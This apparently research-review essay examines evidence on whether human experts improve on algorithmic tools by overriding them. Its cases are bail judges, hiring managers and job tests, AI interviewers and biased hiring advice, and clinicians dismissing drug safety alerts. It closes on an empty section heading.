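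Much of that gap comes from a difference in threshold. The doctors admitted 86 per cent of patients and missed about 1 per cent of those who had a bad outcome. The rule admitted 40 per cent and missed 27 per cent of them, which few hospitals would accept. It is more informative to compare the two at the same admission rate. If doctors had admitted everyone who scored above 0, they would have admitted 88 per cent of patients and been right 53 per cent of the time. With a cutoff above 1, they would have admitted 80 per cent and been right 60 per cent of the time. By interpolation, the score would be right about 55 per cent of the time at the doctors' actual admission rate, the same as the doctors.

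Alur and colleagues give a simple example of how an expert with extra information can do no better than a formula without it. The outcome is the sum of X, which the formula includes, U, which only the expert knows, and some luck. The formula uses X precisely. The expert notices only whether X and U are positive or negative, and her judgement varies from day to day. Her predictions contain information about U, but her crude handling of X can add more error than that information removes. Meehl's readers of case files had a similar problem.

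A positive test may be a reason to find out what doctors are noticing and add it to the score. If they are noticing which patients take blood thinners, one more question on the form might capture most of that information. The test doesn't justify letting doctors override the score whenever they like, because it can't show how useful their information is, which doctors have it, or whether most of their overrides are right.

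A negative result is also weak evidence if few pairs are informative. With 100 pairs instead of 1,000, only six swaps mattered in the bleeding study. Five of them made the decisions worse, which gave a p-value of 0.061, so the same doctors would have narrowly missed the usual threshold of 0.05.

The test works best when the tool has few inputs, because exact matches become rare as inputs are added. When the researchers used every pair they could make, 265 of the 1,808 pairs were not exact matches. In such pairs, a doctor may be responding to a recorded difference. An agency can instead match people on the tool's score alone, which more directly tests whether overrides add anything to that score. But an expert could then pass the test by making better use of the recorded facts, without having any private information.

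#### When the decision changes the outcome

The test also treats the expert's decision as a forecast that doesn't affect the outcome. This is doubtful even in the bleeding study, because an admitted patient may have a procedure that he would not have had if sent home, which makes the decision to admit him look right. Alur and colleagues reply that a specialist, not the emergency doctor, usually decides on the procedure. This reduces the problem, but the specialist still sees only admitted patients.

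Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues (2025), in *Discretion in the Loop*, extend the test to decisions that are meant to change the outcome. They studied five advisers at Georgia State University who recorded their actions in 5,269 meetings and had software that flagged at-risk students. An adviser who sends a student to a tutor is trying to change the student's grades, so predicting them well is not enough. The action counts as expert only if it helps the student, the adviser chooses it because of a circumstance missing from the software's data, and it helps this student more than it would help one without that circumstance.

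Schechtman and colleagues prove that data on students' records, advisers' actions and later results cannot on their own establish whether advisers are good at choosing whom to help. In three hypothetical colleges, 80 per cent of students with a tutor pass, compared with 60 per cent of students who have the same records but no tutor. At the first college, advisers give tutors to the students whom tutoring helps most. At the second, they assign tutors at random, and tutoring helps everyone equally. At the third, tutoring has no effect, but advisers give it to motivated students who were already more likely to pass. Only the first college has expert advisers, but the data from all three look the same.

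Expertise therefore requires a link between advisers' actions and students' results after allowing for the recorded facts, unless opposing effects cancel exactly. But such a link isn't enough to prove expertise, because it shows only that the action affects somebody's results, that advisers are using information outside the records, or both. Any effect could be harmful. A negative link is also ambiguous, because good advisers may give the most help to students with troubles that the records don't show.

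Five types of adviser action passed the test, and the researchers estimate that about two-thirds of the actions taken were "plausibly" expert. They supported this with the advisers' written comments, which mention money problems, career plans and personal circumstances. The comments are good evidence that advisers had private information, but weaker evidence that using it helped. The researchers also lacked the software's past risk scores, so they could not identify when an adviser went against one.

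### Goals that the outcome leaves out

All of these tests evaluate a decision by an outcome that someone chose to measure. Suppose a judge releases a woman with a high risk score because nobody else can look after her children, and the woman then misses a hearing. The judge may have known this was likely and accepted the risk for the children's sake. If so, the missed hearing would count as a failed prediction in the data even though the judge had assessed the risk correctly.

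A *payoff* is anything that makes a decision better or worse in the eyes of the person making it. If researchers count only some payoffs, an expert who cares about the others will look less skilled than she is. Kleinberg and colleagues call this the problem of omitted payoffs. They therefore ask researchers to specify which payoffs they are counting before claiming that a machine would do better.

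One answer is to study decisions with a narrow purpose, which is a large part of why so much of the research is about bail. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi contrast bail with sentencing, where judges also consider deterrence and what punishment the offender deserves. A tool that predicts reoffending addresses only part of what judges consider in sentencing, so a sentence that departs from its recommendation may still be a good one. The mid-Atlantic city's bail law is much narrower, but judges don't always follow it, so Angelova and colleagues also looked for signs that judges had other goals.

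A judge who worries about violence but not about missed hearings might do badly on a measure that counts them equally, so the researchers repeated the analysis for missed hearings, new arrests and violent arrests separately. The results were similar. They also weighted each kind of misconduct by an estimate of its cost to society. On that measure 91 per cent of judges did worse than the tool, compared with 90 per cent in the main analysis, and more than nine in ten of the judges who had done worse in the main analysis did so again. Judges who did better on accuracy also tended to do better on fairness, which makes it less likely that the others were accepting less accuracy in return for smaller racial disparities.

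A judge might also be lenient with a particular kind of defendant. She might release young people more readily than their risk justifies, for example, because she thinks jail will ruin them. Across all her cases, she would then seem to rank defendants badly. But if that is her only departure from the tool, she should do as well as it does when defendants are compared only with others of a similar age. Angelova and colleagues split their cases by race, age, education and seriousness of the charge. In every group, at least 74 per cent of judges still did worse than the tool.

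I find these checks fairly convincing for goals that depend on a recorded fact. They can't rule out a goal that depends on something the court doesn't record, such as the woman's children. A judge who often made such exceptions could do badly in every subgroup and on every measure of misconduct. She would still be falling short of what the law in that city requires, but training her to predict better would not change her decisions.

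## Hiring managers who go against a job test

*Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018) examined whether managers hire better by following a job test or by trusting their own judgement. To avoid the missing-outcome problem, it compared managers with one another. The managers who most often went against the test made hires who left sooner than their colleagues' hires did. If managers went against the test only when they knew something it missed, these managers should have made better hires.

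### A test in three colours

The data come from a company that sells the test, and cover 15 firms hiring for the same low-skilled service job. The researchers could not name the job, but they liken it to data entry, call-centre work or marking standardised tests. The median worker stays 99 days, and the first several weeks are paid training. These firms therefore care a great deal about how long new hires stay, which is the study's main outcome.

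Applicants spend 30 to 60 minutes answering online questions about their skills, their personality and how they would handle situations that come up in the job. An algorithm turns the answers into a green, yellow or red score, based heavily on which answers have correlated with longer tenure. Of the applicants in the study, 48 per cent scored green, 32 per cent yellow and 20 per cent red. The firms encouraged managers to use the scores but mostly let them hire whomever they preferred. These managers work in human resources and generally don't supervise the people they hire. On average, they hired 23 per cent of the green applicants in a pool, 18 per cent of the yellow and 8 per cent of the red.

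The firms introduced the test at different locations at different times, so Hoffman and colleagues could compare locations that had it with locations that didn't, after allowing for lasting differences between locations and for the month of hiring. They had records of nearly 266,000 hires, about a third of them made after testing began. Testing raised tenure by 0.23 log points, or just over 25 per cent.

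*Testing versus Manager Discretion in Hiring*, a summary by the NBER, the research organisation that circulated the 2015 draft, puts the gain at about 15 per cent. The later estimate of 25 per cent allows for the fifth of workers who were still in their jobs when the data ended. Among workers who had already left, the later version finds a gain of only about 14 per cent. By all three estimates, the test helped even though managers could ignore it. But these firms had chosen to buy the test, and others might gain less.

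### The exception rate

The test gives a ranking but doesn't say how many people to hire. Hoffman and colleagues count an exception whenever a manager hires a yellow applicant while a green one goes unhired, or a red applicant while a yellow or green one goes unhired. They do this separately for each pool, meaning all the applicants whom one manager could have hired at one location in one month. The exception rate is

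(yellows hired × greens unhired + reds hired × (greens unhired + yellows unhired)) ÷ maximum possible exceptions

The maximum is the number of exceptions the manager would have made by filling the same number of jobs with the lowest-rated applicants, reds first and then yellows.

Suppose five greens, three yellows and two reds apply for three jobs. A manager who hires the lowest-rated applicants first takes both reds and one yellow. Each red is hired over five greens and two yellows, and the yellow is hired over five greens, so the maximum is 2 × 7 + 5 = 19.

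| Whom the manager hires | Exceptions | Exception rate |
|---|---|---|
| 3 greens | 0 | 0% |
| 2 greens, 1 yellow | 1 × 3 = 3 | 16% |
| 2 greens, 1 red | 1 × (3 + 3) = 6 | 32% |
| 1 yellow, 2 reds | 5 + 14 = 19 | 100% |

A manager who drew three names from a hat would average about 38 per cent.

The formula takes the number of hires as given, so a manager doesn't get a high rate merely by hiring more people than a colleague. It resembles the fixed-rate comparison for judges in this respect. But the rate isn't comparable with the override rates from the bail courts, because hiring one yellow applicant over three greens counts three times.

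Real pools averaged 260 applicants, and the average exception rate was 22 per cent. In the pools that supplied 86 per cent of hires, managers made fewer exceptions than random hiring would produce, so most of them took some account of the test. Some managers made far more exceptions than others, with a standard deviation between managers of about 10 percentage points.

### Shorter stays

Among managers at the same location, those whose exception rate was one standard deviation higher hired people who stayed for about 7 per cent less time. The gap was about 6 per cent after Hoffman and colleagues also adjusted for local unemployment, the size of each applicant pool and its mix of colour-coded test scores. This second estimate is barely statistically significant, and the data are compatible with a gap anywhere from almost zero to about 10 per cent. They calculate that a firm staffed by managers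 who rarely make exceptions (the 10th percentile) would keep its workers about 15 per cent longer than one staffed by managers who often do (the 90th).

The same pattern holds across locations. The test lengthened tenure by about 26 per cent at a location with an average exception rate, but the estimates imply a gain of only about 10 per cent where the rate was one standard deviation higher.

The researchers interpret these results with a simple model. A manager values a candidate at

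(1 − k)a + kb

where a is the candidate's worth to the firm, b is anything else that attracts the manager, and k is the weight on b. The manager has some private information about a. Better information leads to more exceptions and better hires, while a higher k leads to more exceptions and worse hires. If managers with more exceptions make worse hires, k must be above zero for at least some of them.

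But b could reflect many things, such as a preference for people who share the manager's hobbies or an honest misreading of the interview, so the study can't distinguish a manager with the wrong goals from one with poor judgement. The study also compares managers with each other, so a manager who makes few exceptions might still choose them well, even if colleagues who make many do not.

### Could the managers have been right?

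Hoffman and colleagues tested the exceptions by looking at applicants who were passed over one month and hired later. If a manager had good reason to choose a yellow over a green, the yellow should stay in the job longer than that green did once hired. Instead, the passed-over greens stayed about 4 per cent longer, though this difference could be due to chance. Managers who hired reds did clearly worse, as the greens and yellows they had passed over stayed roughly 14 and 12 per cent longer than those reds.

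This is good evidence against hiring reds and weak evidence against hiring yellows. All three gaps were larger in the 2015 draft, at 24, 17 and 8 per cent. The comparison is also a little unfair to the managers, because it includes only those passed-over applicants who were still interested when a manager eventually wanted them. The rest may have been less promising.

Managers who made more exceptions did not hire faster workers at the six firms that recorded output per hour, such as calls handled or tests marked. These records covered about a quarter of all hires. The estimated effect on output was slightly negative, and Hoffman and colleagues could rule out any gain larger than about 2 per cent of a standard deviation. Workers who stayed longer also tended to produce more per hour. I think this largely rules out the possibility that managers were accepting shorter stays in return for faster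 workers in this kind of work, although the figures cover only people who had finished training and only some of the firms' customers.

A manager may also know the local job better than the test does, but a fact that applies to a whole site can't explain why managers there get different results. For example, greens at one site might soon find better work nearby, which would give every manager there a reason to prefer yellows who will stay. The study mainly compares managers at the same location, and the average worker was at a location with 11 managers. Greens also outlasted yellows, and yellows outlasted reds, at every kind of location the researchers examined. However, the researchers couldn't fully rule out that managers at one site were recruiting for different customers or shifts.

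A bigger problem is that the data record hires but not job offers. If every green applicant turns the job down and the manager then hires a yellow one, the records show an exception she didn't choose to make. To reduce the effect of one unlucky month, Hoffman and colleagues averaged each manager's exception rate over many pools, 18 on average. They also repeated the analysis using only pools with at least as many green applicants as jobs, which supplied 84 per cent of hires, and the results held. The average pool had about 125 green applicants for about 50 jobs, so many would have had to decline before the manager ran out.

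Still, the study treats people as available for four months after they apply, and many would have found other work by then. A manager who is slow to phone applicants would lose more of the good ones. His exception rate would rise and his hires might be worse, even if he never preferred an applicant rated yellow to one rated green. Controls for the local labour market don't account for this, because managers in the same office can differ in how quickly they call. Taking away a slow manager's freedom to overrule the test wouldn't help.

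None of the firms randomly assigned which managers could overrule the test, so the study doesn't show what a ban on exceptions would do. Hoffman and colleagues warn that limits on discretion could demoralise managers and would waste what the better-informed ones know. The comparison also somewhat favours the test, because its designers built it largely to predict how long people stay, and the study measures managers' performance mainly by the same outcome.

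The researchers are also cautious about applying their findings to skilled work. The workers they studied perform one task, alone, and are supervised by someone other than the person who hired them. A manager's judgement may be more useful where the work is complex or done in teams, or where the manager will supervise the recruit and can learn from mistakes. They cite research on scientific grants which found that reviewers' judgements of proposals contained useful information that CVs and other quantitative measures lacked.

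### Screening software engineers

Cowgill (2020), in *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms*, tested a hiring algorithm on skilled applicants. A large company had trained it on four years of applications for software-engineering jobs to predict from a résumé who would get an offer. It scored about 40,000 new applications and gave some 800 of them at least a 10 per cent chance of an offer. Half of these applicants, chosen at random, automatically got an interview. The other half went to the company's experienced screeners, who didn't know the algorithm existed.

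The screeners interviewed about 50 per cent of their half and rejected about 30 per cent. The rest withdrew. In the automatic half, people like the rejected 30 per cent got interviews, and Cowgill could work out how they did:

success rate = difference in offer rates ÷ difference in interview rates

For every 100 applicants, automatic interviews added about 30 interviews and 11 offers, so about 37 per cent of the extra interviews led to an offer. The interviewers didn't know how any candidate had been selected. Cowgill reports that candidates picked only by the machine were 14 per cent more likely to get an offer than those picked by both the machine and the screeners, and 18 per cent more likely to accept one. Those who joined the company also wrote and deleted more code. The paper is an unfinished draft with some comparisons left blank, so I trust the direction of these results more than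 their size.

The screeners had seen no recommendation, so their rejections were not overrides. In the automatic half, the company later told the screeners what the algorithm had chosen and asked whether they agreed. Excluding withdrawn applications, they agreed in 85 per cent of cases, compared with 60 per cent when they judged without knowing its choice. They also rated each candidate from 1 to 5. On their own, these ratings helped predict who would pass the interviews, but they added nothing once the algorithm's score was included.

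The screeners had no detectable private information, which is not very surprising because they and the algorithm were reading the same résumés. The experiment doesn't rule out that a manager who has met a candidate knows something the score doesn't capture. One of its outcome measures, passing an interview, is also a human judgment, although the results for code support the same conclusion.

The algorithm did best with people whom the screeners tended to undervalue, such as graduates of less prestigious colleges and applicants without a referral or previous experience. It could learn about them only because some earlier screeners had interviewed such people while others rejected similar ones, and many of those interviewed did well. If every screener had turned them away, the algorithm would have had no successes to learn from and would probably have turned them away too.

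This gives overrides a value that accuracy tests don't measure. When a manager hires someone the tool would reject, its designers see an outcome they would otherwise have missed, and they can learn from it even if the override was a mistake. Economists call this exploration. Cowgill points out that the noise in screeners' decisions is an inefficient way to explore, and that firms that follow an algorithm consistently may lose even that exploration. An employer who wants to keep learning could instead interview a small random sample of low-scoring applicants. That would produce cleaner data than managers' exceptions, which depend on whom they happen to like.

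*A Brave New World of Hiring*, a working paper from Monash University in Australia, partly avoids the missing-outcome problem by following applicants into the wider labour market, where people whom one recruiter rates poorly can still find jobs. An AI assessment predicted applicants' later success in employment substantially better than human recruiters did.

### When the machine does the interview

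Managers usually say they learnt their private information in the interview. In *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025), an AI voice agent conducted the interviews and human recruiters made the hiring decisions. The recruitment company in the study received 70,884 applications for entry-level customer-service jobs in the Philippines. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of research on AI recruitment, reports that the company randomised 67,056 of these applications and that 53,660 went directly to an AI or a human interviewer. The other applicants could choose, and 78 per cent chose the AI.

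The AI used the same interview guide as the recruiters. Afterwards, every applicant took a test of language and analytical skills, and a recruiter reviewed the interview and the test scores before deciding. Of the applicants interviewed by the AI, 9.73 per cent got an offer, compared with 8.70 per cent of those interviewed by a human. The AI group were also 18 per cent more likely to start work and 17 per cent more likely to stay at least a month. The company's recruiters had predicted that the AI would do worse on interview quality, offers and retention.

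If the recruiters had simply lowered their standards for people they hadn't interviewed themselves, the extra hires should have left sooner, but the retention figures show no sign of that. Jabarian and Henkel add in the 2026 version of the paper that new hires' productivity didn't fall either.

The AI made no recommendation, so this experiment contains no overrides, but it weakens one argument for them. If an AI can draw out at least as much useful information as a recruiter does, and leave a transcript, then a tool could use much of what a manager learns face to face, or an auditor could check it. Recruiters also gave the language test more weight, and the interview less, when the AI had done the interviewing. Perhaps people trust a conversation more when they were part of it. The experiment doesn't show whether the new weights improved recruiters' choices, because the interviewer and the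 weights changed together.

These results come from one company, one country and one kind of job. After the study ended, Jabarian accepted an unpaid advisory post with the company. Recruiters also judge only the applicants who are willing and able to complete the AI interview. In this study, 5 per cent ended it because they didn't want to talk to a machine, and another 7 per cent had technical problems. In one *Better Together* (2025) field experiment, also with real vacancies, only 1,108 of the 4,323 people invited to an AI interview completed it.

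### Too few overrides

Human review is supposed to catch a tool that favours one group over another, and some laws rely on it. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) tested whether it does. In the study, 528 people in the United States screened résumés for 16 jobs, ranging from housekeeper to nurse practitioner. In each round, they had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three people to interview. Two qualified candidates were White and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, and the researchers had checked that their work histories were about equally good. The fifth candidate was plainly unqualified.

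Participants had to choose three people, so anyone who avoided the unqualified candidate chose two from one group and one from the other. The researchers recorded which group got two places. They varied the simulated AI advice from round to round and based its moderate bias on how three real language models ranked similar résumés. The results for the better-paid jobs follow.

| Advice shown | Tool favoured White candidates | Participants favoured White candidates |
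|---|---|---|
| None | n/a | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate bias towards White candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Total bias towards White candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Moderate bias towards non-White candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Total bias towards non-White candidates | 0% | 9% |

People treated the two groups about equally without advice, but reproduced the tool's bias almost exactly when its advice was moderately biased. Even when the tool recommended only one group, about nine in ten people favoured that group too. Even among people who called the advice poor, advice that recommended only non-White candidates for the better-paid jobs cut the chance of favouring White candidates by about 45 per cent.

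The four qualified candidates were equally good, so a participant who took the tool's two choices and added a third still got three suitable people. Following the advice was therefore not a mistake in any single round. The harm comes from repeating the pattern over many rounds, and each person saw only three rounds with advice, two of them biased. The result differs slightly from automation bias, since no single case gave participants evidence that the tool was wrong. It may be more worrying for employers, because a reviewer who looks at one case at a time is unlikely to notice that a tool tips close decisions in the same direction, and the employer would have to look for the bias in the totals.

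The participants came from an online panel and had no stake in the outcome. Professional recruiters might resist biased advice more, although people with hiring experience did no better in this study. Some participants first took an implicit association test, which measures how quickly someone links a racial group with high or low status. Their choices matched racial stereotypes about 13 per cent less, but no individual comparison was statistically significant. The shift also appeared in rounds without biased advice, so the test may have changed people's own preferences without making them more critical of the tool.

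This kind of influence can also reduce bias. In a field experiment by Avery and colleagues, evaluators rated women lower than men, but the gap closed when they saw the applicants' AI scores. In both studies, people moved towards the tool's assessments, and whether that helped depended on the tool.

Recruiters now also use AI for tasks that produce no recommendation to override. *Resume-ing Control* (2026) reports interviews with recruiters who let AI draw up the criteria for a job or summarise their conversations with candidates. Several passed the summaries on to hiring managers, apparently with little checking, and the recruiters didn't recognise how much the AI was shaping decisions. If a summary leaves out a candidate's best answer, the hiring manager may reject her without overriding a recommendation, so a count of overrides won't include the case.

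## Clinicians who dismiss safety alerts

When a doctor orders a drug, prescribing software checks the order against the patient's record and a database of drug hazards. An alert appears if, for example, the drug interacts with one the patient already takes, the record lists an allergy to it, the dose is too high for the patient's kidneys, or someone has already ordered the same drug. The doctor can change or cancel the order, which counts as accepting the alert, or override the alert by signing the order as it stands. Some alerts also include a prompt for a reason, which the doctor can usually pick from a menu.

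Doctors override most safety alerts, though few of their orders may trigger one. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies of overrides. In one of them, about 8 per cent of two million outpatient orders triggered alerts, and doctors overrode 53 per cent of the alerts, so they went against the software on at most about 4 per cent of orders.

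### Why most alerts are false alarms

Suppose doctors write 10,000 orders, and 50 of them would cause serious harm that a different drug or dose would prevent. Safety alerts fire on 45 of those 50 and on 5 per cent of the safe orders.

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous order | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Safe order | 498 | 9,452 | 9,950 |
| Total | 543 | 9,457 | 10,000 |

Only 45 of the 543 alerts, or 8 per cent, are about a dangerous order. In general, the share of alerts that are real is

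ps ÷ (ps + (1 − p)f)

where p is the share of orders that are dangerous, s is the share of dangerous orders that trigger an alert, and f is the share of safe orders that do. When p is tiny, the false alarms swamp the real ones even if f is small. Making the rules catch all 50 dangerous orders would raise the share of real alerts only to 9 per cent. Halving f would raise it to 15 per cent.

A doctor who responded perfectly to these alerts would override 92 per cent of them. Another doctor might override all the false alarms and also 20 of the 45 real alerts, letting 20 dangerous orders through. Her hospital would not notice the problem from her override rate, which would be 95 per cent, or from the share of her overrides that were right, which would be 96 per cent.

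Real alerts can be about this unreliable. *Drug interaction alerts in older primary care patients* found that only one alert in eleven justified action before the patient's next regular visit. In the other cases, the doctor was already dealing with the risk or the alert was irrelevant. In *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support*, reviewers found 28 of 382 alerts (7 per cent) clinically relevant. That sample probably makes alerts look worse than they are, because the researchers picked 20 drugs whose alerts doctors often overrode.

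Older studies found far fewer false alarms. A 2006 review by van der Sijs and colleagues cites two, in which 36.5 and 39 per cent of alerts were false. Much of the difference probably comes from how studies define a false alert. The review distinguishes correct alerts from useful ones. An alert may correctly state that two drugs together can cause bleeding, but it is no use to a doctor who has already ordered blood tests to watch for that. In one of the two studies, reviewers examined cases where doctors had overridden a correct alert and agreed with the doctor in 95.6 per cent of them.

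Some false alarms have simple technical causes. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* reports that one pairing of two kinds of blood thinner produced half of all "very severe" interaction alerts at a large teaching hospital, because the software searched too wide a span of time for drugs that might overlap. Doctors in a Boston hospital got similar false alarms when they switched a patient from one blood thinner to another, because the software assumed the patient would keep taking the first one.

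### Override rates since 2006

Van der Sijs and colleagues found that doctors overrode between 49 and 96 per cent of safety alerts. The main exception was serious overdose warnings, of which they overrode about a quarter.

Poly and colleagues reviewed studies up to 2019 and found that the range had hardly changed, at 46 to 96 per cent. Doctors overrode 46 to 95 per cent of allergy alerts, 56 to 96 per cent of interaction alerts, 82 to 97 per cent of dose alerts and 74 to 97 per cent of kidney alerts. For alerts about drugs that are risky in old age, the range was 2 to 87 per cent.

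Two later reviews pooled override rates for interaction alerts. *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* (2024) put the rate at 90 per cent, based on 16 articles. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025), a preprint not yet peer reviewed, put it at 79.8 per cent, with individual studies ranging from 55 to 96 per cent. The 2024 review found that almost all the variation between its studies reflected real differences rather than chance, so neither average is a good benchmark for an individual hospital.

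### What reviewers find in the charts

Researchers assess whether overrides were right by asking pharmacists or doctors to read the patients' charts and judge each override against written criteria. Nanji, Seger and Slight (2018), in *Medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides in inpatients*, studied a 793-bed teaching hospital with an older, home-built system, where staff overrode nearly 340,000 alerts in three years. Reviewers judged about 60 per cent of overrides appropriate.

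Wong and colleagues, whose study Poly and colleagues include, examined six intensive care units at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston in 2016 and 2017. Staff overrode 88.5 per cent of about 24,000 alerts. Two pharmacists reviewed 2,448 of the overrides, choosing common and clinically important kinds of alert, and judged 82 per cent appropriate.

| Type of alert | Nanji: overridden | Nanji: overrides judged appropriate | Wong: overridden | Wong: overrides judged appropriate |
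|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allergy | 82% | 97% | 84% | 83% |
| Interaction | 68% | 62% | 92% | 82% |
| Duplicate drug | 52% | 98% | n/a | n/a |
| Dose | n/a | n/a | 97% | 44% |
| Kidney function | n/a | 2% | 97% | 88% |
| Old age | n/a | 26% | 2% | 14% |

The kidney alerts show how hard it is to grade doctors by this measure. An earlier study of intensive care at the Boston hospital, when it still used its own software, found only 27 per cent of kidney overrides appropriate, compared with 88 per cent in the later study. The share probably rose because the alerts got worse, not because the doctors' judgment improved. The hospital had tailored its old kidney rules to fire only when they mattered, so ignoring one was usually a mistake. The commercial system that replaced them also fired on routine orders for potassium and magnesium. Those alerts, which doctors were right to dismiss, made up half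 of the kidney overrides in the later study.

By contrast, intensive care staff accepted nearly all of the old-age alerts, and reviewers judged 18 of the 21 overrides inappropriate. A low override rate may mean that an alert is well targeted, in which case the few overrides deserve the closest review.

#### Harm after an override

Wong and colleagues also checked whether patients who received the drug came to harm. They counted 16.5 harms per 100 inappropriate overrides and 2.7 per 100 appropriate ones. These figures are simple averages of the rates for the five types, so the 21 old-age overrides count as much as about 1,800 interaction overrides. For interactions alone, the rates were 11.4 and 2.0.

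That is still a large gap, but appropriate interaction overrides outnumbered inappropriate ones by more than four to one. If patients in both groups were equally likely to get the drug, a little under half of the harm followed overrides that the reviewers had judged appropriate. Some of this harm was unavoidable, since a doctor may have good reason to accept a risk and the patient may still be harmed.

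The gap probably also overstates the damage that bad overrides did. Of the 56 harms, 52 were only "potential", meaning that something else could have caused them. At least 36 were a lengthened QT interval, a sign on a heart tracing that a dangerous rhythm is more likely. The reviewers considered a patient's starting QT interval when they judged the override, and they counted any later reading above 500 milliseconds as a harm. They were therefore more likely both to judge an override inappropriate and to record a harm if the patient started at 495, even if the drug did very little. The one life-threatening event was a cardiac arrest in a patient whose interval was already 535 on admission.

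### A good reason or a habit

A justified override and a careless one look the same in the computer's log. Van der Sijs and colleagues break the response to an alert into steps: the doctor reads it, understands it, weighs the drug's benefits against the danger, and selects the option she intended. A justified override includes every step, but a doctor who overrides out of habit clicks the alert away unread. In one survey, 22 per cent of general practitioners admitted overriding interaction alerts without checking them.

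Paracetamol (acetaminophen) was the drug most often involved in allergy overrides in the Boston study. Of 99 such overrides where the drug matched a recorded allergy, only 10 involved patients whose record listed paracetamol alone. The others had reacted to a combination, such as a tablet that also contains the opioid oxycodone, and the software couldn't identify which ingredient had caused the reaction. A doctor who learns from the patient that he takes paracetamol at home without trouble has private information that settles whether the alert applies. If the record is wrong, her override is corrective. Another doctor may dismiss the same alert because she always dismisses paracetamol alerts. She will usually be right too, but she will also dismiss the alert for a patient who really is allergic.

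The reasons doctors enter seldom show which of these two cases applies. Poly and colleagues found that the most common were "will monitor" and "patients have tolerated before". The log doesn't show whether the doctor monitored the patient, but "will monitor" can be checked against the chart, because a doctor who meant it will usually have ordered a test. Poly and colleagues also describe a doctor who overrode an alert about the antibiotic vancomycin because the patient had tolerated it before. The patient then developed a rash. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*, a study of two Saudi hospitals, found that doctors gave no reason for 38 per cent of overrides.

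Chart reviewers can't see what the doctor was thinking either. They judge whether her decision was defensible, so an override that was right only by luck counts as appropriate, and a sound decision may count as inappropriate if she never wrote down the fact that justified it. A reviewer who has read that the patient's heart rhythm became unstable two days later may also find it hard to judge the override without hindsight. Wong and colleagues hid the verdicts on appropriateness from the people who judged harm, but they don't describe hiding information about harm from the people who judged appropriateness. The two pharmacists agreed on 92 per cent of overrides, which shows that they applied the criteria consistently, but not that the criteria were right.

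Most of these studies also leave out the alerts that doctors accepted. The sample of 382 alerts is an exception, with 182 that doctors hadn't overridden. Since only 28 alerts in the whole sample were relevant, at least 154 of those 182 were not. Some doctors may have changed a good prescription because of a false alarm, which would be automation bias if the evidence in front of them showed that the alert was wrong.

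### Alert fatigue

The usual explanation for careless overrides is *alert fatigue*, in which alerts take up so much of a doctor's time and attention that she starts to ignore even the important ones. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes two ways this could happen. A doctor may have too much work and too many uninformative alerts to sort through, or she may have seen the same alert so often that she no longer responds to it.

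There is some evidence that doctors accept a smaller share of alerts when they receive more. When the Boston hospital moved to its commercial system, the number of alerts rose about fivefold, and doctors overrode a larger share of some types. In one study that van der Sijs and colleagues cite, override rates for definite allergy alerts rose from about 50 to about 75 per cent over five years. The Saudi hospitals generated 323 alerts for every 100 drugs ordered for inpatients, and their doctors overrode 95 per cent of all alerts.

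These comparisons don't isolate the effect of the number of alerts. The new alerts in Boston were less relevant as well as more frequent, and they appeared when the doctor signed the order instead of when she first entered it. A study by Bryant and colleagues also casts doubt on fatigue as the explanation. Doctors in that study saw an average of only 1.3 interaction alerts a day but still overrode about 95 per cent of them, and those who saw more alerts were no more likely to override them. So few alerts are unlikely to cause fatigue, and the doctors may instead have learnt that the alerts were rarely worth acting on.

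Hospital staff describe something similar in *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, a 2026 interview study. Some said poor alerts tired them less because they had stopped relying on them. They resented alerts that came at the wrong moment, such as a prompt to update a patient's resuscitation status that appeared when a doctor had opened the chart for another purpose.

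Fatigue and learned distrust can both lead a doctor to override an alert, but a hospital would treat the two causes differently. Showing a tired doctor fewer alerts should help even if the remaining ones are no more accurate. A doctor who has learnt that nine in ten alerts are wrong has no reason to change until that proportion falls.

#### Fewer alerts and better ones

The 2024 meta-analysis found that override rates were still high even after hospitals had greatly reduced the number of alerts. Such reductions can still help doctors. In the worked example, halving the false-alarm rate removes nearly half of all alerts, which would save a perfect doctor a lot of time, even though her override rate would fall only slightly, to 85 per cent.

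Another approach is to sort alerts into tiers so that the most serious ones stand out. Van der Sijs and colleagues collected mixed results on this. In one study, doctors overrode 27 per cent of serious overdose alerts and 53 per cent of minor ones. In another, they overrode 89 per cent of the most serious interaction alerts and 85 per cent of the least serious.

*Applying Clinical Decision Support Design Best Practices* describes a randomised trial in 28 primary care clinics that compared a software vendor's standard alert with one that researchers redesigned with the clinics' input. A planned check partway through found that the standard alert had not changed a single prescription, so it was interrupting clinicians without any benefit.

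It is also unclear how much patients benefit when doctors follow alerts. *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes* (Holbrook, Silva and colleagues, 2025) found only eight trials and controlled studies of interaction alerts, covering 43,413 patients. Alerts roughly doubled the odds that doctors prescribed as advised. They cut the odds of the harmful interactions they targeted by an estimated 14 per cent, but the data are compatible with anything from a 44 per cent fall to a 34 per cent rise. If most alerts barely help patients, overriding them usually does little harm.

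Alerts that warn of a deteriorating patient have the same base-rate problem, because few patients on a ward are about to collapse at any given moment. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, a 2026 review of wearable sensors, found 48 studies of how alerts affected staff, and the effects were mainly negative in 30 of them. Nurses ignored alarms, including some that could have signalled a real decline, and in a few cases staff switched them off.

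Hospitals can test the effect of such alerts by hiding some of them, as the Dane County researchers did with bail recommendations. *Electronic early notification of sepsis in hospitalized ward patients* describes a plan for such a trial in 45 wards of five Saudi hospitals. The software checks for signs of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, in every ward from the start. The researchers hide all the alerts at first, then reveal them in five more wards every two months, in random order.

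### The dangerous few

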